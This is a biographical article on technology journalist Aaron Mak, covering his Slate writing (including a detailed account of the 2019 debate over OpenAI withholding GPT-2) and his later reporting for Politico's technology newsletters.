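# Aaron Mak: from Slate technology writer to Politico tech reporter

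## Education and writing at Slate

Aaron Mak is an American journalist who covers technology. He wrote for Slate, an online magazine of news, politics and culture, and later joined the technology team at Politico, a politics and policy news organisation. That team produces the newsletters Morning Tech and Digital Future Daily. His dated Slate articles run from December 2017 to February 2019, but he may have joined earlier and left later.

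Mak probably studied at Yale. The New Journal (2016), a student-run magazine at Yale College, listed an Aaron Mak among its senior editors in April and October 2016. The link to the Slate writer is based on the name, and neither masthead gives a degree or class year.

Before joining Slate, Mak had written for the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and Politico, according to his entry on Slate's staff page, *Who We Are*, so his later job at Politico was a return of sorts. The entry lists him as an editorial assistant at Slate but omits the dates and roles of his earlier work. The page has no reliable date, but it must be from 2017 or later because it refers to Slate's president joining the company that year.

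The same page lists Will Oremus as a senior technology writer and April Glaser as a staff writer on technology and business, but Mak's entry doesn't list a subject for him. Slate also ran a technology section, Future Tense, with the think tank New America and Arizona State University to explore how emerging technologies affect policy and society.

In a December 2017 essay, Mak described hiding his Asian American identity when he applied to college, and asked what that choice meant. Selective American colleges had long been accused of holding Asian applicants to a higher standard, and a group called Students for Fair Admissions had sued Harvard over it in 2014. The accusation was connected to the fight over affirmative action, which in admissions means considering race to help groups that colleges have historically excluded or under-admitted.

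Mak offered two readings of his decision to hide his identity, depending on whether the discrimination is real. If it is, he was getting around "a policy that treats me unfairly". If it isn't, he had fallen for a myth meant to discredit affirmative action for the benefit of a white majority. In that case, the myth also harms other Asian applicants, who grow more anxious as they keep hearing that they must disguise who they are.

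This was a first-person essay presenting Mak's own argument, whereas the views people express in his news reporting are not necessarily his.

His technology writing included an article on the fight over Donald Trump's Wikipedia page. InsideHook's undated summary of the piece, *The Battle Waged Over Donald Trump’s Wikipedia Page*, cites Mak for the figure of more than 28,000 revisions to the page since 2004. Wikipedia lets users change its articles in real time while aiming for reliable information in a neutral tone, and Trump's page strained that arrangement. InsideHook describes editors constantly trying to outdo one another in pettiness, with entries aimed at both Trump and his adversaries. Wikipedia counts minor corrections as revisions too, so the figure shows that the page was heavily edited, but not how many of the edits were hostile.

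The latest of the dated bylines is on an article about OpenAI's decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating AI model. Currier (2019), in a blog post that borrows the article's headline, *When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?*, dates the article to 22 February 2019.

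## The 2019 Slate article on withholding GPT-2

Mak's article appeared eight days after the San Francisco AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2019), in *OpenAI's Recent Announcement*, complained of press headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Mak began by correcting such headlines, then compared OpenAI's decision with earlier disputes over publishing dangerous research and included experts' views.

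Currier quotes Mak's own observation that the announcement had "sparked a debate". The remark on whether anyone can stop scientific progress comes from one of the experts, Robert Frederking, a language technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

### What GPT-2 did and what OpenAI kept back

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. By adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again, the model could produce a page or more of prose that matched the style and subject of the opening. In the best-known sample, it continued two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes into a nine-paragraph news story.

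OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also translate and summarise a little without being trained for those tasks, though far less well than the best specialised systems.

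The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model writes. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's trained parameters (its "weights"), the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would let them do it with little effort.

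OpenAI was less certain about withholding GPT-2 than the headlines suggested. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it did not know whether it was right, and accepted that some researchers could build their own copy. It hoped only to limit the number of early copies and give researchers time to discuss what should happen next. It also pointed to long-running debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity about when to publish, so OpenAI had itself invited the kind of comparison Mak made with older disputes.

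### The arguments over the decision

The main benefit withholding GPT-2 could offer was time, as Howard (2019) argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* the day after the announcement. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually help others prepare before they publish the details. An attack that comes without such a warning is called a zero-day, and Howard, a co-founder of the AI group fast.ai, didn't want AI research to treat zero-days as normal. Another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, which left some time to prepare.

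Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, gave astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, as an example of what people should prepare for. When someone flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the fakes were detectable because nearly all of them followed the same format. Human writers can vary their wording, but they are slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments, and its trouble staying consistent over long passages would hardly matter in a two-sentence comment.

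Zelikman was replying to *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, 2019), which distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about photo editing protects people because they stop automatically trusting photographs, but knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from them. Stalin could erase enemies from the photographic record partly because few viewers knew this was possible, whereas Photoshop has done fairly little harm among a public that knows about it. On this view, the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its capabilities as widely known as possible.

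Zelikman answered that pictures mostly back up what people tell each other in words, so losing trust in words would do far more harm. Readers might have to give up anonymous discussion, or listen only to people they already knew. Zhang's argument also has a gap, because the public can learn that a machine writes plausible prose without being given access to it. Howard partly answered this by saying that tools people can't try for themselves remain "abstract and mysterious".

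Zhang also argued for openness. AI researchers build on one another's published models and need them to check surprising results. EFF gave the example of BERT, a language model that had already led to a wave of new research less than six months after Google released it in full. If a respected laboratory withheld its model, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy might feel free to do the same. Withholding GPT-2 also stopped independent researchers from studying the risks that OpenAI had listed.

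The two sides were closer on this point than their titles suggest. EFF wanted OpenAI to give the full model to at least academics. Zelikman was willing to let some non-profit institutions have it under contract for defined research. Zhang could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

Replication was the harder problem for those who favoured withholding. Howard estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but a small organisation might not, and Howard thought the best defences would come from the wider community. Zelikman conceded that a copy would probably be online within months and that the actors with most to gain could build their own. Frederking's question of whether anyone can stop scientific progress therefore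 narrowed to how long a delay would last and whom it would hold up. Howard set out both sides but did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe of McGill University described the theory that OpenAI knew a story about dangerous AI would attract reporters and withheld the model to get that story. In a complaint reproduced by The Next Web, the researcher Matt Gardner pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists early access, while no researcher Gardner knew of had seen the large model. Four days earlier, Jack Clark of OpenAI had written that part of the idea was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

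The early access for journalists shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that its fears were insincere. Howard thought the attention was deserved, even though the model involved no real algorithmic leap, because every layperson Howard had spoken to was amazed by it. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, treated the suspicion as a general problem, since any laboratory can exaggerate a danger to excuse self-serving secrecy. Crootof proposed that laboratories explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI had done some of this in February, but EFF wanted a rigorous assessment and found only a bullet-point list of risks.

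EFF's most specific objection was to OpenAI's description of its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means telling a software maker about a flaw, waiting for a repair, and then publishing. EFF argued that the comparison failed in several ways:

- OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model.
- No software maker could repair the problem, because the weakness lay in society's ability to cope with convincing fake text.
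- Waiting would not reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would meanwhile build copies that the public didn't understand.

OpenAI released the full model nine months later, which settled the complaint about the missing date. The complaint about repair has held up better. OpenAI could warn people and help them build detectors, but neither fixes the problem the way a software update closes a security hole. Howard used the comparison only to argue that a warning should come before a release, and EFF's criticism doesn't undermine that argument. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* uses the GPT-2 debate to illustrate how much AI researchers, well beyond OpenAI, relied on ideas from computer security.

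### How the staged release went

In May 2019 OpenAI gave its plan a name, staged release. It would publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and look for harm after each. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, gave the following sizes. (OpenAI had at first put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

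| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger models before their public release, which partly met EFF's request. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

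A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but in August OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human writing, a website with a million genuine comments will have 50,000 of them labelled as machine-written.

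OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no code or documentation for carrying them out. Most people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May.

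This is reasonable evidence that amateurs didn't rush to abuse the smaller models. It is much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. It also couldn't settle whether withholding the full model had been necessary, because OpenAI published the finding at the same time as that model. A lack of misuse up to then is consistent both with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous and with the delay having worked.

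The predictions about copying came true quickly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. But OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 led some developers to be more careful about what they published. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Crootof reported that he wanted to help establish norms for responsible release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back the larger versions of their own text generator, GROVER.

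*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release after GPT-2. It also reports that Stability AI tried a version of this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

In 2026 some developers limit who can use a model's most dangerous abilities, or try to weaken those abilities before release. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable is open to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its weights, so it can't screen users or recall the model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from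 the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so the cuts put Kimi below it, in line with Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing the hacking ability of freely available models. The released model still scored far higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

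## Reporting for Politico's technology newsletters

Mak was working for Politico by 20 November 2025, when Morning Tech listed him among the eight members of its team. It is unclear when he joined or whether he came straight from Slate.

By July 2026 Mak's title was technology reporter, according to Politico's *The Fault Lines of AI Safety* (2026), which announced a panel he was due to join. Politico's *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026), which advertised a similar event a month earlier, gives several colleagues narrower titles, listing separate reporters for Capitol Hill, Silicon Valley, the White House, and "AI and Tech Influence". Mak's title suggests a broader beat, though an events page is weak evidence of what a reporter covers day to day.

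Politico's technology team was expanding in this period. Its head, global technology editor Steve Heuser, had a job that included building up coverage of technology policy in the United States and Europe, according to *Steve Heuser*, an undated Silicon Flatirons biography. In November 2025 Politico hired John Hewitt Jones from Bloomberg Government as a deputy editor. In a memo published in *Politico hires deputy tech editor, names deputy health care editor* (Roush, 2025), Politico's editors told staff that the appointment would strengthen technology coverage in Washington and on Capitol Hill, and that the team had also been growing in California.

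### Politico Pro and the newsletters

Politico Pro is a paid news service for policy professionals such as lobbyists, company lawyers and government staff. It also holds live briefings with Politico's reporters, including Mak's July 2026 panel on AI safety. Politico's announcement called AI safety a "political Rorschach test". People use the term to mean guarding against threats to human survival, protecting children and workers, defending national security, or even avoiding regulations that could slow innovation. The panel was to explain the factions behind these views and how shifting alliances between the industry and the Trump administration might affect regulation.

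Morning Tech covers technology policy in Washington. *Cristiano Lima*, a biography of one of its former writers, groups it with Politico's other "tip sheets", newsletters that tell insiders what is about to happen. Digital Future Daily covers the broader subject of how new technology changes economies and political power. Neither the Morning Tech team list nor the panel announcement mentions Digital Future Daily, so they don't show whether Mak writes for it.

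A policy briefing differs from Mak's 2019 article on GPT-2, which compared one decision with earlier disputes for a general audience. A briefing covers many developments, some in a single line. It focuses on who is doing what and when, and is written for readers who already know the institutions involved.

### The Morning Tech issue of 20 November 2025

*For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025) opened with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. He had raised a pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States to $1 trillion, and left with an agreement to bring advanced American AI technology to Saudi Arabia. Late the day before, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, half to the Saudi company Humain and half to G42 of Abu Dhabi, provided both met security and reporting requirements.

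Miller questioned how much was new in the partnerships Humain had announced with half a dozen companies. The chip designer Qualcomm, for example, said it would open an engineering centre to help Humain install 200 megawatts of data centre capacity, but in May it had already announced the product involved. Qualcomm replied that the new agreement deepened the relationship.

Jon Alterman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the United States wanted the Saudis and the United Arab Emirates on its side in AI rather than China's. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, accepted that guarantees about how the data centres operate could reduce the security risk. But Egan warned that such deals still give leverage to an authoritarian government with strong links to China, and would have preferred to build in more trusted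 countries. The State Department played down the risks to security and human rights, and said the partnership would advance American-led AI diplomacy.

The issue's main exclusive was about whether states may regulate AI. Two Politico reporters, Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui, had obtained a draft executive order meant to stop them. It would have given several federal agencies a part:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
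- The commerce secretary would publish a review of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States found to have strict rules could lose federal money for broadband.
- The Federal Trade Commission would investigate whether the requirements of state AI laws violated the act that the commission enforces.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.

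Miller reported that Trump could issue the order as soon as the next day. A White House official said discussion of possible orders was speculation until the White House announced one. Trump signed an order about three weeks later, the AI news site Transformer reported on 12 December, so the draft was a good guide to what the White House wanted. Early reports like this are useful to lobbyists because they leave time to object, which also means the plans may still change.

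Trump also wanted Congress to override state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress passes it nearly every year. Politico's Benjamin Guggenheim reported the obstacles, citing an anonymous person close to the House Republican leadership. Democrats were wary of overriding state rules while no federal ones existed. The plan also needed support from the senior members of both parties on the armed services committees, and probably from the leaders of the commerce committees. Another person familiar with the negotiations found it hard to see a deal coming together.

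The issue reported that more than 250 groups had signed a letter urging Congress to reject the plan. It labeled the item "First in MT", meaning that Morning Tech had the news before other outlets. The groups included unions and Demand Progress, an advocacy group that now hosts a copy of the issue on its website.

The news from Congress concerned Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make companies liable when their recommendation algorithms promote posts that lead to "foreseeable bodily injury or death". In 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected attempts to hold Google and Twitter responsible for recommending terrorist content.

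Shorter items followed, including job moves and one-line links to other stories, such as a report on schools installing surveillance technology in bathrooms to catch pupils vaping. The calendar listed seven events for that day, including a House hearing on loopholes in export controls for chipmaking equipment. Both think tanks that supplied experts for the lead item were also holding events that afternoon.

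Advertisers use the newsletter to reach the same readers. A project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, sponsored the issue. The project's messages urged Congress to reject the App Store Freedom Act, which it said would force app stores to allow unvetted apps. None of the issue's news items discussed that bill.

Miller has the byline, and the issue credits five colleagues for help: Bordelon, Mui, Guggenheim, Alfred Ng and Cheyenne Haslett, who interviewed both experts. Mak's name appears only in the list of team contacts at the end, which omits three of the five credited helpers and includes five people with no credit. The list is therefore evidence that Mak belonged to the team, but not that he wrote any of that day's items.

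### "A rulebook for the AI in your glasses"

Better evidence of Mak's own writing comes from NewDEAL, a network of Democratic politicians. Its website lists *A rulebook for the AI in your glasses* as a Politico article by Mak, dated 28 October 2026, but the paragraph under that title is not about glasses.

The paragraph describes a report from the NewDEAL Forum, a nonprofit whose members include state officials, that calls on local governments to adopt AI responsibly. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, San Jose Mayor Matt Mahan and Dorcey Applyrs, the mayor-elect of Albany, led the task force behind it. The task force recommends using AI to speed up permits, ease traffic congestion and improve wildfire prevention, and argues that governments shouldn't "focus solely on regulation". The paragraph presents the report as a rebuke to Trump's executive order against state AI rules, but the recommendations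 it mentions are about using AI, so readers learn little about the report's objections to the order.

The date is probably wrong. The paragraph calls Applyrs mayor-elect, so it should predate the start of 2026, when Applyrs became mayor. It also refers to Trump's order as already issued, which suggests December 2025, about ten months before the date on the page.

A likely reason the title doesn't match the text is that NewDEAL copied the whole newsletter's title but only the paragraph about its own report. Morning Tech takes its title from the lead item, as the Saudi issue did, and then moves on to unrelated news. The paragraph says that NewDEAL shared the report exclusively with the Morning Tech team, which would fit an item in that newsletter.

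If so, Mak probably wrote an issue of Morning Tech, which would not have been unusual for a member of the team. Katherine Long had joined in late October 2025 to anchor the newsletter (Roush, 2025, *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*), but Miller wrote the 20 November issue, so the anchor didn't write every one. However, NewDEAL's page doesn't name the newsletter or include the part about glasses. Even if the byline covers a whole issue, a colleague may have supplied the paragraph about the NewDEAL report, as several contributed to Miller's issue.
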